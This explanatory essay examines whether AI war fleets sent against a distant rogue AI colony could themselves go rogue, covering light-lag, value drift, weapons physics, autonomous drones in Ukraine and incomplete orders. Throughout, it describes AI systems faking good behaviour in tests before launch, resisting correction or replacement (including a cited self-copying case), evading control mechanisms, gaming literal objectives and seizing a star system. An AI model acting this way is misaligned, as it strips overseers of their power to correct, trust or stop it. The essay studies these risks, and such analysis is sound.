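# AI war fleets sent against a distant rogue AI colony, and the risk that they go rogue themselves

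## Why a war against a distant AI colony would be left to AI

War against a distant rogue AI is a hypothetical problem in both AI safety and space governance. In it, an AI whose goals its makers reject has settled another star system and taken over the matter and energy there. The makers, or their successors, have since learned to build AI that more reliably does what they want, and they want to remove the colony. Here, "home" is the civilisation that acts, the "rogue colony" is the star system home wants to clear, and the "fleet" is the whole force home sends, including the AI in command and anything that AI builds on arrival.

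Home would have reasons to care about a distant colony. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay that proposes putting an AI enforcer aboard every colonising spacecraft, lists three harms that one star system could inflict on all the others: a wasteful race for resources, a physical catastrophe that spreads from star to star, and suffering on an astronomical scale. But a fleet sent to prevent these harms could pose the same danger, because it would be, much like the colony, a powerful and heavily armed AI, years away from anyone who could correct it.

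### Light-lag

No signal travels faster than light, which causes a delay, called light-lag, of one year each way for every light-year of distance. People can work around it inside the solar system. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, a radio message to Mars takes between three and 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, took 49 years to get one light-day from Earth. *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (Gohd, 2026) reports that it passed that mark on 18 November 2026 and that a signal now takes 24 hours to reach it.

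The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away, roughly 1,550 times as far as Voyager 1. Anyone who sent a question there would wait about eight and a half years for an answer. The wait would be 20 years for a colony 10 light-years away and 2,000 years for one 1,000 light-years away, a distance that is still a small fraction of the galaxy's width.

### Delegating to something out of reach

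Economists would call home the principal and the fleet its agent. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out with discretion, as a manager does for shareholders. The agent usually knows more about the situation than the principal does, and may have different goals. Principals cope by monitoring their agents, rewarding them and, if need be, dismissing them, but none of these methods works well when news takes ten years to arrive.

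The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, describes misalignment as a mismatch between people's true intentions and an AI's understanding and behaviour. Understanding is part of the definition because a system can misread an order that it is fully willing to obey.

Value drift is a change over time in the goals an agent acts on, or in how it interprets them, that its principal did not approve. For example, a fleet's values drift if it slowly widens what it counts as a "threat" while the wording of its orders stays the same. Adopting a revised goal that its principal sends from home does not count as drift.

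Loss of control means that home can no longer stop, correct or replace an AI system, whether or not the system is hostile. Home therefore gradually loses control of even a perfectly loyal fleet as the fleet travels farther away and commands take longer to reach it.

### The argument

The case for worrying about such a fleet has five premises:

1. Removing the colony takes a force on the spot.
2. Home cannot direct that force while it fights.
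3. An AI must therefore hold military power and wide discretion in using it.
4. Such an AI may be misaligned from the start, or may drift later.
5. If it does go wrong, home cannot correct it.

If all five premises hold, sending a fleet against the rogue colony risks creating a second one that is already equipped for war. The premises don't establish how likely this is. The conclusion depends on both of the last two, because a fleet that nobody can correct does no harm unless it goes wrong, and a fleet that goes wrong is manageable if somebody can correct it in time.

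The case for leaving the war to AI depends on home needing to send a force to the colony. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retells an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of war between two galaxies. In it, Millidge sorts the possible weapons into laser beams, projectiles near light speed and invasion ships, and rates the ships as the least promising, at least until the other two have weakened the defender. If home could destroy the colony with a beam, it would not need to send a force. But a beam hits only what is still where the gunners expected it to be, and a wary colony would keep its most important assets moving.

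**Home would struggle to direct a war through message delays of years or decades, because each side's best move depends on what the other has just done.** An essay in The Space Review on life beyond Earth orbit says that with such delays, "Command becomes anticipation." Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, compares these delays to those that ancient empires lived with, and expects serious consequences only once delays reach millennia. That seems right for governing a peaceful colony, but not for fighting. Home can still write orders for the situations it foresees, so how much direction it loses depends on how well those orders can cover decades of surprises.

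Military planners already face a mild version of this. According to another article in The Space Review, on autonomous military spacecraft, signal delay or jamming can make human approval physically impossible. The article proposes "deferred accountability", in which the spacecraft records every decision it makes on its own and the chain of command audits the record once contact returns. If a fleet were 10 light-years away, the audit could not begin until 10 years after the fleet fired. People at home might learn something for their next fleet, but they could not undo the damage.

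**An AI with wide discretion.** Home could instead send people, who would also be on the spot, but the length of the voyage makes that harder. Early interstellar missions will probably fly without crews and rely on AI, according to Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), which discusses a paper by the engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter. Even in the 1970s, the British Interplanetary Society designed its Project Daedalus starship to repair itself and fly past Barnard's Star with no help from Earth.

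A flyby probe needs little judgement, but a war fleet would have to find an intelligent opponent, decide which things belong to it and remove them. That makes the fleet closer to what Hein and Baxter call a "Philosopher" probe, which explores without a fixed programme and can manufacture things from local material. One design they consider could rewrite its own code and even set its own goals.

Speed is also a problem for a human commander, even one aboard ship. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a feedback loop on Earth in which AI speeds up combat, people can no longer assess the battlefield in time, and militaries come under pressure to hand decisions to AI. This handover is gradual in one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where human operators first command drone fleets remotely and militaries leave almost all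 control to AI only as the systems improve. Home would have no such trial period because it would have to grant the authority before launch. How much authority it grants would depend on the weapon, and the most serious decision left to the fleet would be whether to attack.

**An AI that goes wrong.** This is the most disputed premise, and nobody has direct evidence on it. The forum post *Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) considers it from the enemy's side and argues that a rogue AI could not trust its own distant agents. Any of them might see a chance to take over, and they could use stealth and communication delay to move before the master system could react.

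A commenter disagrees, arguing that an accurate copy of the master starts out with the master's goals, that simpler copies can supervise one another, and that a lone defector would hold one star system surrounded by loyal ones. The reply is that copies in different circumstances still develop slightly different goals, and that fighting makes the problem worse because resources used in combat are unavailable for internal discipline.

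If the commenter is right, the rogue AI benefits more than home does, because copying preserves whatever goals the original has. A rogue AI can copy itself, whereas a civilisation of people must first solve the alignment problem of getting its own intentions into a machine. A single fleet would also have no loyal neighbours to contain it if it went rogue. Home would have to rely on testing the fleet before departure and on whatever keeps its goals fixed in flight and through copying.

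**Home could not correct the fleet in time.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that a sufficiently advanced military AI on Earth might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and find a way around it. At interstellar distances, even a cooperative fleet would receive corrections years late and would act on its old goal until they arrived. If the fleet refused correction, home could only send another fleet, to which the same five premises would apply. Recall raises the question of whether home could design a fleet that accepts late orders and disbands when its work is done.

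### How little has been written

No published work appears to cover the whole scenario, from the choice of weapon to the fleet's disbanding. Wiblin refers to "the tiny literature that exists on all of this", which concerns wars between civilisations and includes little on how an attacker would keep control of its own forces. Ćirković notes the lack of "serious strategic studies" of interstellar warfare.

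Writers also disagree about whether such wars would happen at all. The philosopher Phil Torres argues that expansion into space makes catastrophic conflict likely enough to justify delaying that expansion as long as possible (summarised on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Ćirković replies that interstellar war is close to a contradiction in terms, because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and plunder would never be worth the journey. The point about plunder does not apply to home, which wants the colony gone and has no use for its goods. The defenders' advantage matters, though Ćirković makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance, and home might or might not have such a lead. Wiblin adds that an attacker with a concrete aim, such as stopping something it opposes, might achieve it more efficiently by negotiation or trade.

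One experiment on communication delay, *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), had language models play alien civilisations that encountered one another. With instant communication, militaristic civilisations declared war immediately. With delays, they still attacked less developed neighbours directly, but prepared first when the neighbour was equally or more developed. The models were playing governments deciding whether to go to war, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a fleet would behave once under way.

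Evidence from today's AI systems applies to the fleet only by analogy, because researchers study these systems on Earth, over short periods, with people nearby who can switch them off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a case in which an AI tried to copy itself over the model meant to replace it. Such a case shows that trained systems could resist replacement, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a fleet of unknown design would resist after decades in flight.

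### Three ways a fleet can fail

The fleet may be misaligned at launch and still pass the tests at home, either because the tests missed the flaw or because the fleet behaved well so that it would be allowed to leave. The mission could then end badly even if the fleet doesn't change during the voyage.

The fleet's goals may instead change on the way. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) recounts a crude version of this from the literature on self-replicating probes, in which mutated probes stop exploring and start to prey on the others. A fleet could fail this way even if it left with exactly the right goals, and no test before departure would have found anything wrong with it.

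The fleet may also keep its goals but apply them disastrously. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes an example on Earth, in which leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their defence policies and encode them directly into their drone fleets. The drones attack as soon as a state crosses a red line, and these attacks cascade into a war that kills almost all humans, even though every drone does what its government told it to do. Similarly, an interstellar fleet might be ordered to destroy everything the rogue AI controls, then arrive to find that the colony also houses billions of minds its home civilization would have wanted to spare.

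These failures would be hard to tell apart from home, since each might produce the same silence or the same report of success. They also call for different precautions, some of which conflict. Rigid orders leave the fleet less room to reinterpret its goals over a long flight, but they make it more likely to carry out an old instruction that does not fit the situation. Allowing the fleet more judgement reduces that danger but requires more trust in its values.

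## Choosing the weapon and how much judgement it must carry

Light-lag keeps home from steering a battle, so the fleet must act without waiting for orders. How much it must decide for itself depends on which weapon home sends and how old home's information is when the fleet acts on it. A homing missile and a general can both act without waiting for orders, but only the general could go on to found a rogue colony.

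### The last-order time

Suppose the colony is D light-years away and the fleet flies at a constant fraction b of the speed of light. Ignoring the time it needs to speed up and brake, the fleet arrives D/b years after launch by home's clocks. A radio message covers the same distance in D years. The last-order time, the latest that home can send a message and have it reach the fleet before the fleet arrives, is therefore D/b − D, or D(1/b − 1), years after launch.

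If the colony is D light-years from home, an order that reaches the fleet on arrival was sent D years earlier, by people who saw the colony as it had been D years before that. Any order from home is therefore based on information about the colony that is at least 2D years old when the fleet arrives, however fast the fleet flies.

A fleet travelling at half the speed of light reaches a colony 10 light-years away in year 20. The last order that can reach it by then leaves home in year 10. The fleet's first report from the colony gets home in year 30, and the reply reaches the fleet in year 40. People at home can keep transmitting throughout, but for the fleet's first 20 years at the colony, every message it receives comes from senders who don't know what it found there.

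| Speed (b) | Fleet arrives | Last order leaves home | First report reaches home | Reply reaches fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | year 100 | year 90 | year 110 | year 120 |
| 0.5 | year 20 | year 10 | year 30 | year 40 |
| 0.9 | year 11.1 | year 1.1 | year 21.1 | year 31.1 |
| 0.99 | year 10.1 | year 0.1 | year 20.1 | year 30.1 |

A faster fleet gives home less time to change its orders. The last-order time divided by the length of the voyage is 1 − b, so at b = 0.5 home has half the voyage in which to send an order that will arrive in time, and at b = 0.9 it has a tenth. At b = 0.99 it has about five weeks.

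Home also sees the fleet late. At the last-order time, home's newest possible report from the fleet dates from year D(1/b − 1)/(1 + b). At half light speed that is year 6.7, when the fleet has covered a third of the distance. At b = 0.9 it is seven months after launch. If a fault first appears later than that, home cannot respond before the fleet arrives.

All this seems to favour a slow fleet, but a slower fleet arrives with older intelligence. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between civilisations, calculates an attacker's intelligence lag by adding the time a signal takes to reach the attacker to the attacking force's travel time. For a colony 10 light-years away, the lag is 21 years at 90% of light speed, 30 years at 50% and 110 years at 10%. Korhonen warns that an attacker that underestimates how fast its victim develops may arrive with technology centuries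 behind the victim's. Home could radio newer intelligence to a slow fleet on the way, but this would help the fleet update its plans more than its hardware.

A slower fleet also gives the colony more warning. Light from the launch reaches the colony after D years and the fleet arrives after D/b years, so a colony that sees the launch has D(1/b − 1) years to prepare. This equals the last-order time, so any speed that gives home an extra year to revise its orders also gives an observant colony an extra year of warning.

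So light-lag forces home to delegate only the decisions that depend on facts it cannot predict 2D years ahead. Home can predict where a planet will be in 20 years, but not where a ship will be if its owner doesn't want to be found. How much that matters depends on the weapon.

### Beams

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) begins with lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent), which an attacker would fire from large arrays around its own stars. Only light travels to the target, so people at home could debate each shot for as long as they liked. The arrays would not look hostile, because a civilisation might build similar equipment to transmit power.

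The gunners, however, aim with information that will be two years old for every light-year of distance when their beam arrives, or 20 years old for a colony 10 light-years away. If a habitat there changed its velocity by one metre per second, less than walking pace, it would drift about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position in that time. A beam that lit up a circle 1,000 kilometres in radius would miss it, and one wide enough to cover the whole region would be about 400,000 times weaker at any point. A spotter craft near the colony would not help, since its report would take ten years to reach the gunners and the beam would take another ten to arrive.

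An anonymous physics critique of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises a more basic objection. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the critique puts the radius of the spot at 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture, where the aperture is the width of the transmitting array. Turned round, the formula gives the array that a given spot requires:

aperture = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / spot radius

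Millidge imagines arrays thousands of kilometres across hitting regions a few hundred kilometres in radius in a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away. According to the critique, such a shot would need an aperture of 10^14 to 10^15 metres.

The objection is right in principle, but its figure of 10^14 metres looks too high. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the formula gives an array about 10^11 metres wide, or roughly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (A maser with a wavelength of a millimetre would need 10^14.) Even the infrared array would be tens of thousands of times wider than those Millidge has in mind. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (sgeos, 2026) reaches a similar view by considering energy supply: an attacker may be able to extract enough energy and still fail to deliver it at a useful density.

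The problem nearly disappears between neighbouring stars. At 10 light-years, the same infrared light and a spot 1,000 kilometres in radius require an aperture of about 115 kilometres. That would be huge by present standards but modest for a civilisation that sends fleets to other stars. Light would cross an array of that size in less than a thousandth of a second, so the critique's other objection, that nobody could synchronise a galaxy-sized array during a battle, doesn't apply.

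At that range a beam could easily hit planets and any collectors in predictable orbits around the star, though Millidge expects a wary defender to assume in advance that those will be lost.

### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that moves at a large fraction of light speed and destroys its target by impact, without a warhead. By Korhonen's figures, each 1,000 kilograms carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT at half the speed of light and 131 billion tonnes at 99% of it. Korhonen estimates the combined energy of all the world's nuclear weapons at 6.5 billion tonnes.

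These projectiles take more energy than a beam and their mass is never recovered, but they can observe what lies ahead. In Millidge's account, the attacker launches them at a broad region, and they survey it as they approach, choose their targets and steer with small thrusters until impact. The final homing is simple enough that the software, Millidge writes, "could even be made today".

Homing is only part of the job, because it means tracking a known object, which takes sensors and control loops. Choosing a target means deciding which objects in view belong to the enemy, and a clever enemy will deploy decoys. Home could list the targets before launch, though the list might be 20 years out of date, or it could give the projectile a description and let it find whatever matches. Matching a description requires a good recognition system, but still a specialised one that need not understand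 the war or plan more than a few hours ahead.

A kill vehicle is also unlikely to start a new rogue colony, because it cannot stop. If it hits, it destroys itself, and if it misses, it leaves the system at nearly the speed of light. It might still destroy the wrong target, and so might a whole volley if every vehicle carried the same faulty description of the enemy.

The defender can respond by pushing the projectile aside. Millidge argues that this takes little energy, since a laser only has to blind the sensors and boil off enough of the surface to give a slight sideways push. The critique disputes this. To make a million-tonne projectile miss a target 100 kilometres in size, starting one light-hour out, the defender has about 4,000 seconds and must change the projectile's sideways speed by 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take about 10^20 joules. But getting that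 projectile to 0.9 of light speed takes at least 10^26 joules, so even by the critique's estimate the defender uses about a millionth of the energy the attacker did.

The colony's defence depends on seeing the projectile in time. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble could detect a large probe moving at 0.12 of light speed only when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, which would leave 12 to 24 hours of warning. A mature colony would presumably watch its sky far better, but home would presumably make its projectiles colder and darker.

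### A present case: jammed drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots, which pushes decisions onto the weapon. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that jamming has forced Ukrainian pilots to rely on onboard AI to seek out targets. One pilot described a strike at 20 kilometres, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, that would have been impossible without the AI.

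The drones get this freedom late in the flight and for a narrow purpose. Operators fly the aircraft to a designated area, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026) describes shorter-range drones that fly autonomously for the last several hundred metres. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

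On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes how such drones probably work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a general target, such as a petrol station, and on the approach it picks the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank, from the types it has learned to recognise. The Insider reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching its target tank.

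The drones are a fair model for a kill vehicle because in both cases someone chooses the area and the kind of target, and the machine handles an approach that nobody can supervise. The Zaporizhzhia strike also shows that a weapon can kill bystanders through clumsiness, without any change in its goals.

AI-guided drones are a weak model for anything larger. Jamming lasts minutes, and engineers can work around it. Some Ukrainian units now fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in charge. A pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press expected more of these drones and called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that copes badly with moving vehicles. No cable can remove the light-speed delay between home and a distant fleet. A drone's commander also learns the result soon enough to change the next day's orders, which commanders at home could not do for the fleet.

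### Invasion ships

The third class in Millidge's essay is the ship that slows down and stays. Its great weakness is braking. A rocket has to carry its braking fuel all the way, so it burns more fuel accelerating at the start, and its exhaust points straight at the colony while it brakes. According to the critique, a ship could save that fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas of space. But the sail would glow, so the colony would still see the ship coming.

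The fleet's position gets harder after it arrives, because it has no supply line and the colony's factories are already running. It can't practically carry an industrial base across ten light-years, so it has to build one. Millidge pictures the invaders as small self-copying machines, or replicators, that slip through gaps in the defences and find places to hide and grow, ideally among metal-rich wreckage. They would survey the defender at close range, send copies to weakly held regions and eventually build power stations and beam weapons. Wiblin calls this the attacker's "long game". Beam weapons are especially useful at this stage, because firing from within the colony's star system cuts the targeting lag from 20 years to minutes or hours.

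This is also where the danger to home is greatest. Suppose, for illustration, that the replicators double in number every year. One machine would become about a million in the 20 years before home's first informed reply could arrive, and each round of copying could introduce errors in their goals. By then, the few ships that home launched would have grown into an industrial power.

No list of instructions could cover such a campaign. The fleet would have to decide what to mine, when to hide, which signals are traps and which objects belong to the enemy, while the enemy tries to mislead it. It would need something close to a general AI, meaning one that can handle the range of problems a capable person can, including problems its makers never thought of.

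| Weapon | What it must decide on the spot | AI it needs there | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Nothing | None | It hits the wrong place or an empty one |
| Kill vehicle | Its final course, and perhaps its target | Specialised: homing and recognition | It destroys the wrong thing once |
| Invasion ship | How to build, hide, fight and grow | Close to general | It holds a star system |

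Home would prefer to stop at the second row, but whether it can depends on its aim. If the aim is to cripple the colony, beams and kill vehicles might be enough, and home could fight the whole war without sending a general AI.

An attack probably won't let home be sure that the colony is gone. Korhonen breaks a successful attack into four conditions: the attacker identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and faces no third party willing to intervene. With 95% confidence in each, the attacker still has a nearly one in five chance of being attacked in return, and with 90% it is about one in three. Survivors are the hard part, because a rogue AI might need only one working replicator in a distant orbit to start again, and home would be looking for it from 10 light-years away.

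As a remedy, Korhonen considers a long occupation by automated sentinels that destroy survivors as they appear. The sentinels could be fairly simple machines if home let them destroy anything that moves or gives off heat. Home would then not need to send a general AI, but the sentinels would destroy every innocent thing in the system, and the rogue AI might well learn to fool them. The more carefully home wants the sentinels to choose their targets, and the smarter their enemy is, the more they resemble the invasion fleet that home was trying to avoid.

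### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The balance between attack and defence affects how long the war lasts, and so how much the fleet has to do alone. Millidge argues that war between galaxies is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it. Millidge considers two evenly matched civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart, each with the energy of a whole galaxy. The attacker must spend energy accelerating everything it sends, then wait millions of years to learn whether its first salvo worked. The defender has its telescopes, factories and lasers close by. Bombarding it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog", because it can scatter into billions of habitats on irregular orbits.

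The essay allows two exceptions. The first is that an attacker using few resources could defeat a young or careless civilisation by surprise. The second is for neighbouring solar systems, where Millidge concedes that offence and defence are "much more finely balanced". The defender has only a small edge there, because beams can be aimed using more recent information and projectiles arrive with less warning. Both exceptions might apply to a war against a rogue colony if home acted early. But acting early favours a fast fleet, which is the kind home can control for the shortest time.

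According to the critique, defence probably does win between galaxies, but the argument is circular because it assumes equal sides. Home and the colony would hardly be equal, since home might have many star systems to the colony's one, or the colony might have grown throughout the fleet's voyage. Neither essay offers a way to estimate which lead would be larger, and a large enough lead on either side would matter more than any general advantage of defence.

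Others think that space favours the attacker outright. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that the classical view of defence as the stronger form of war depends on conditions found on Earth, where defenders have concealment, fortified positions and nearby supply bases, and an attack loses strength as it advances. Space is transparent and remote, which in Kleitz's view removes most of those benefits and gives the advantage to whoever keeps the initiative. Kleitz is writing about conflict between states, and the point about supply bases looks weakest at interstellar range, where the colony can draw on the industry of a whole star system while the fleet has only what it brought. A fleet that could supply itself from local material would fit Kleitz's argument better.

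Gwern's *Colder Wars* describes the advantages an attacker would have in an interstellar war. An attacker can come from any direction, the defender may get almost no warning, and a large guided body such as an asteroid can correct its own course as a "fire-and-forget" weapon. Gwern grants that defenders have advantages too, since they can dig in, dump waste heat into oceans and shoot at whatever they can see. But an asteroid could also carry lasers, and even if they lost every exchange, the attack would succeed as long as the asteroid survived until impact. Gwern leaves open which side would have the overall advantage.

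Gwern and Millidge disagree less than it seems, because they have different targets in mind. Gwern's attacker wants to kill the population of a planet, and Millidge agrees that planets are extremely vulnerable. A planet is also harder to protect by deflection, since a defender deflecting a projectile from one light-hour out would have to push it about 64 times as hard to make it miss something of the Earth's radius as to make it miss by 100 kilometres. The main question is therefore whether the colony still depends on anything large and fixed when the attack arrives. A rogue AI that expects an attack from home has good reason to avoid such dependence.

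The harder the war is to win, the more power home must hand to the fleet. If attack is easy, home can strike once with simple weapons and delegate very little, but if defence is strong, it needs a force that can survive for decades, build its own industry and outthink an entrenched opponent.

### Sending a crew instead

People could supply the judgement that an invasion needs, and the distance is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because clocks on a fast ship run slow. Time aboard equals time at home multiplied by √(1 − b²), where b is the ship's speed as a fraction of light speed. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, use this standard formula to work out how living travellers could cross the galaxy. A flight of 11.1 years at b = 0.9 lasts 4.8 years on board. Living bodies can't stand violent acceleration, so Reiss and Feng assume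 about 10 metres per second squared, close to Earth's gravity. At that rate a ship could speed up to 0.9 of light speed, cruise, and brake to a stop 10 light-years away in 12.3 years of home time, or about six and a half years on board. The main drawbacks would be the mass of living quarters and supplies, and the energy needed to move it all.

The crew would still depend on machines to get there. At 0.9 of light speed, a 100-kilogram object in the ship's path would hit it with the energy of nearly three billion tonnes of TNT. Reiss and Feng, who consider far faster ships, note that a defender who knew the route could scatter such objects along it, and that a ship can protect itself by flying unpredictably. At this speed the crew would also see 21 years of the colony's history go by in under five, so they would have less time to think about each event.

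Once the fleet arrived, a human commander would be too slow to direct the fighting but not to make the largest decisions. The choice of whether to attack, let the machines start copying themselves or accept an offer of terms can often wait a day or a month. A crew with a real veto over these decisions would be a worthwhile safeguard. It would be less useful if the crew saw the colony only through the fleet's AI, because the AI could steer their decisions by choosing what to show them.

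A human crew would be subject to the same light-lag as an AI, and its members would have interests of their own. Korhonen expects that distant colonies would decide about war and peace independently of their home world, and a war fleet with its own industry would soon be, in effect, a colony. Gwern quotes a passage from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow* in which every interstellar invasion is in effect a suicide attack, because even if the ships come back, almost everyone the crew knew will have died, so the force may as well settle where it wins. That is too pessimistic for a target colony 10 light-years away, since a crew could be home within 25 years, but it is about right for one 1,000 light-years away, where the crew would have to stay loyal to a society they could never rejoin.

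Home might instead send emulated people, software that reproduces the workings of particular human brains. Nobody has made one. They would need no food or air, could withstand hard acceleration and might think fast enough to follow the fighting, and they would start out with human values without anyone having to specify them. But home would have to trust that the emulations were faithful, and, like other software, they could be copied and edited, perhaps by the emulated people themselves. Reiss and Feng doubt whether a synthetic being engineered to endure anything without discomfort would still count as human, and the same doubt would apply to an officer whom home had altered for a century of war.

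A crew of either kind would have minds whose ambitions and weaknesses are familiar to people at home from long experience. That makes it easier to guess how the commander might go wrong, and perhaps less likely that the commander leaves with alien goals. But the fleet would be no easier to correct, because an admiral who decided to keep the conquered system would have the same weapons as a misaligned AI.

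## Writing orders that must hold for decades

Whether an AI or a crew commands the fleet, people at home write its departure orders from old information. They can amend the orders until the last-order time, but even when they send the final amendment, they can only guess what the fleet will meet.

### What the orders must settle

Home has to state an objective and define the enemy. When home last observed the colony, it may have been one AI in one star system. By the time the fleet arrives, that AI may have copied itself, rewritten itself, or built simpler systems that run mines and have no part in the conflict. If the orders define the enemy as anything descended from the first AI, they include the mining systems. If they define it as anything that resists, a patient enemy can avoid attack by not resisting at first, while innocent systems that defend themselves become targets.

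Some methods are worth forbidding even if they would win the war. Projectiles that miss could fly on towards other inhabited stars. If the fleet built a second AI on the spot to outwit the first, people at home would have two unfamiliar AIs to deal with.

The colony may also have reformed, offered to surrender, or split into factions, one of which asks the fleet for help. If the fleet's orders don't mention surrender, it may in effect refuse any offer. *You Will Be Annihilated*, a short story by Hank, a US Air Force officer, imagines a hive mind that turns down every offer of surrender because its only objective is to annihilate its enemy. The story is not evidence of how an AI would behave, but the same logic applies to anything that pursues a single goal literally.

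The fleet's machines can copy themselves, so the orders must limit the fleet's growth. If they limit only the number of machines, the fleet may build bigger ones. A limit on total mass is harder to evade, but a colony that knew the limit would only have to outgrow it. Copies of the commanding AI need a separate and much lower limit than copies of a digging machine, because each additional commander must interpret the orders the same way. In Hank's story, the hive mind creates advisers and tells them their purpose is annihilation. They decide they would rather survive, and they turn on the hive mind.

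The orders must also define when the war ends, by a date, a condition at the colony or a message from home. Otherwise the fleet stays at war by default. The fleet must still find out when the chosen condition has been met.

### Three objectives, read literally

OpenAI once rewarded an AI system with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the case to show how an objective can be right for the situations its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. Any objective that home gives the fleet could fail in the same way.

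| Order | A literal reading that defeats it | An obvious repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the colony's capacity to launch probes" | The fleet wrecks every launcher and leaves. The rogue AI rebuilds them, or radios a copy of itself to a receiver that an earlier probe built at another star. | Add "permanently", and cover transmissions |
| "Remove the rogue AI" | The AI has long since handed over to successors that run different code. The fleet finds the original switched off and reports success. | Add "and its successors" |
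| "Make the system safe for home" | The fleet destroys everything in the system, then keeps out all newcomers, including settlers and inspectors from home, because any of them might build something dangerous. | Add "and open to home" |

The first order is the easiest to check, since the fleet can count launchers. But the word "permanently" means the repaired order needs a garrison with wide powers, much as the third order does, because nobody can permanently stop an intelligent opponent from building launchers without destroying it or guarding it forever.

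If the second order also covers "successors", the fleet would have to decide which AIs count. It would have to judge them by their goals, which are hard to observe, because an AI could learn from the rogue AI's records without adopting any of its goals, or share all of its goals without having any code in common.

The repair to the third order depends on the fleet recognising its home government. After a long voyage, that government may be gone, and two rivals may both claim to be its successor. If the fleet chooses between them, it is deciding for itself who has authority over it.

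### Why no set of orders is complete

Economists call the ideal agreement between a principal and an agent a complete contingent contract. It fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. If home could write such a contract for its fleet, light-lag would hardly matter, because the fleet's orders would already contain the right response to every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can't routinely write such contracts even for ordinary business. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

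Several obstacles to writing the fleet's orders get worse with distance. Drafters cannot think of every contingency, and an intelligent enemy has decades to invent new ones. Some conditions are impossible to verify, such as "the rogue AI is gone", which a single hidden survivor would make false. Drafting also takes effort, but this is the one obstacle that people at home could do much about, since they have years to write and machines to help.

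People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill the gaps. Home can revise its orders using only what it learns before the last-order time, and there is no court at the colony. Home could send a separate, unarmed AI with the sole power to interpret the orders. This AI might catch a commander that distorted their meaning, as long as the two did not share a flaw, which they well might if the same people had trained both in the same way.

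Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, which will ignore a vase in its path. A worker hired on the same terms walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because if she broke it she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind. Courts and customs fill in what the written contract leaves out. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and then nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI that can consult norms outside its own reward.

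A fleet could carry a detailed model of home's norms, and home could radio updates during the voyage. When the fleet reached a colony 10 light-years away, its newest update would be 10 years old, which seems tolerable. At 1,000 light-years, the update would be 1,000 years old, and the fleet might think it was allowed to do things that home had since come to regard as crimes.

### Narrow rules or a broad purpose

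An order can state a rule, such as "destroy the launchers in these orbits", or a purpose, such as "make the system safe". People at home can test a rule on imagined cases before launch and can later tell whether the fleet obeyed it, but the rule may require the wrong action in a case nobody imagined. A purpose covers those cases too, but people at home cannot check in advance how the fleet will interpret it.

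Rules also distort effort. Economists have found that people who are paid for results that are easy to measure put less effort into work that is harder to measure, as when a teacher whose salary depends on test scores teaches to the test. Similarly, a fleet scored only on how many launchers it destroyed would have little reason to avoid killing people who lived near them.

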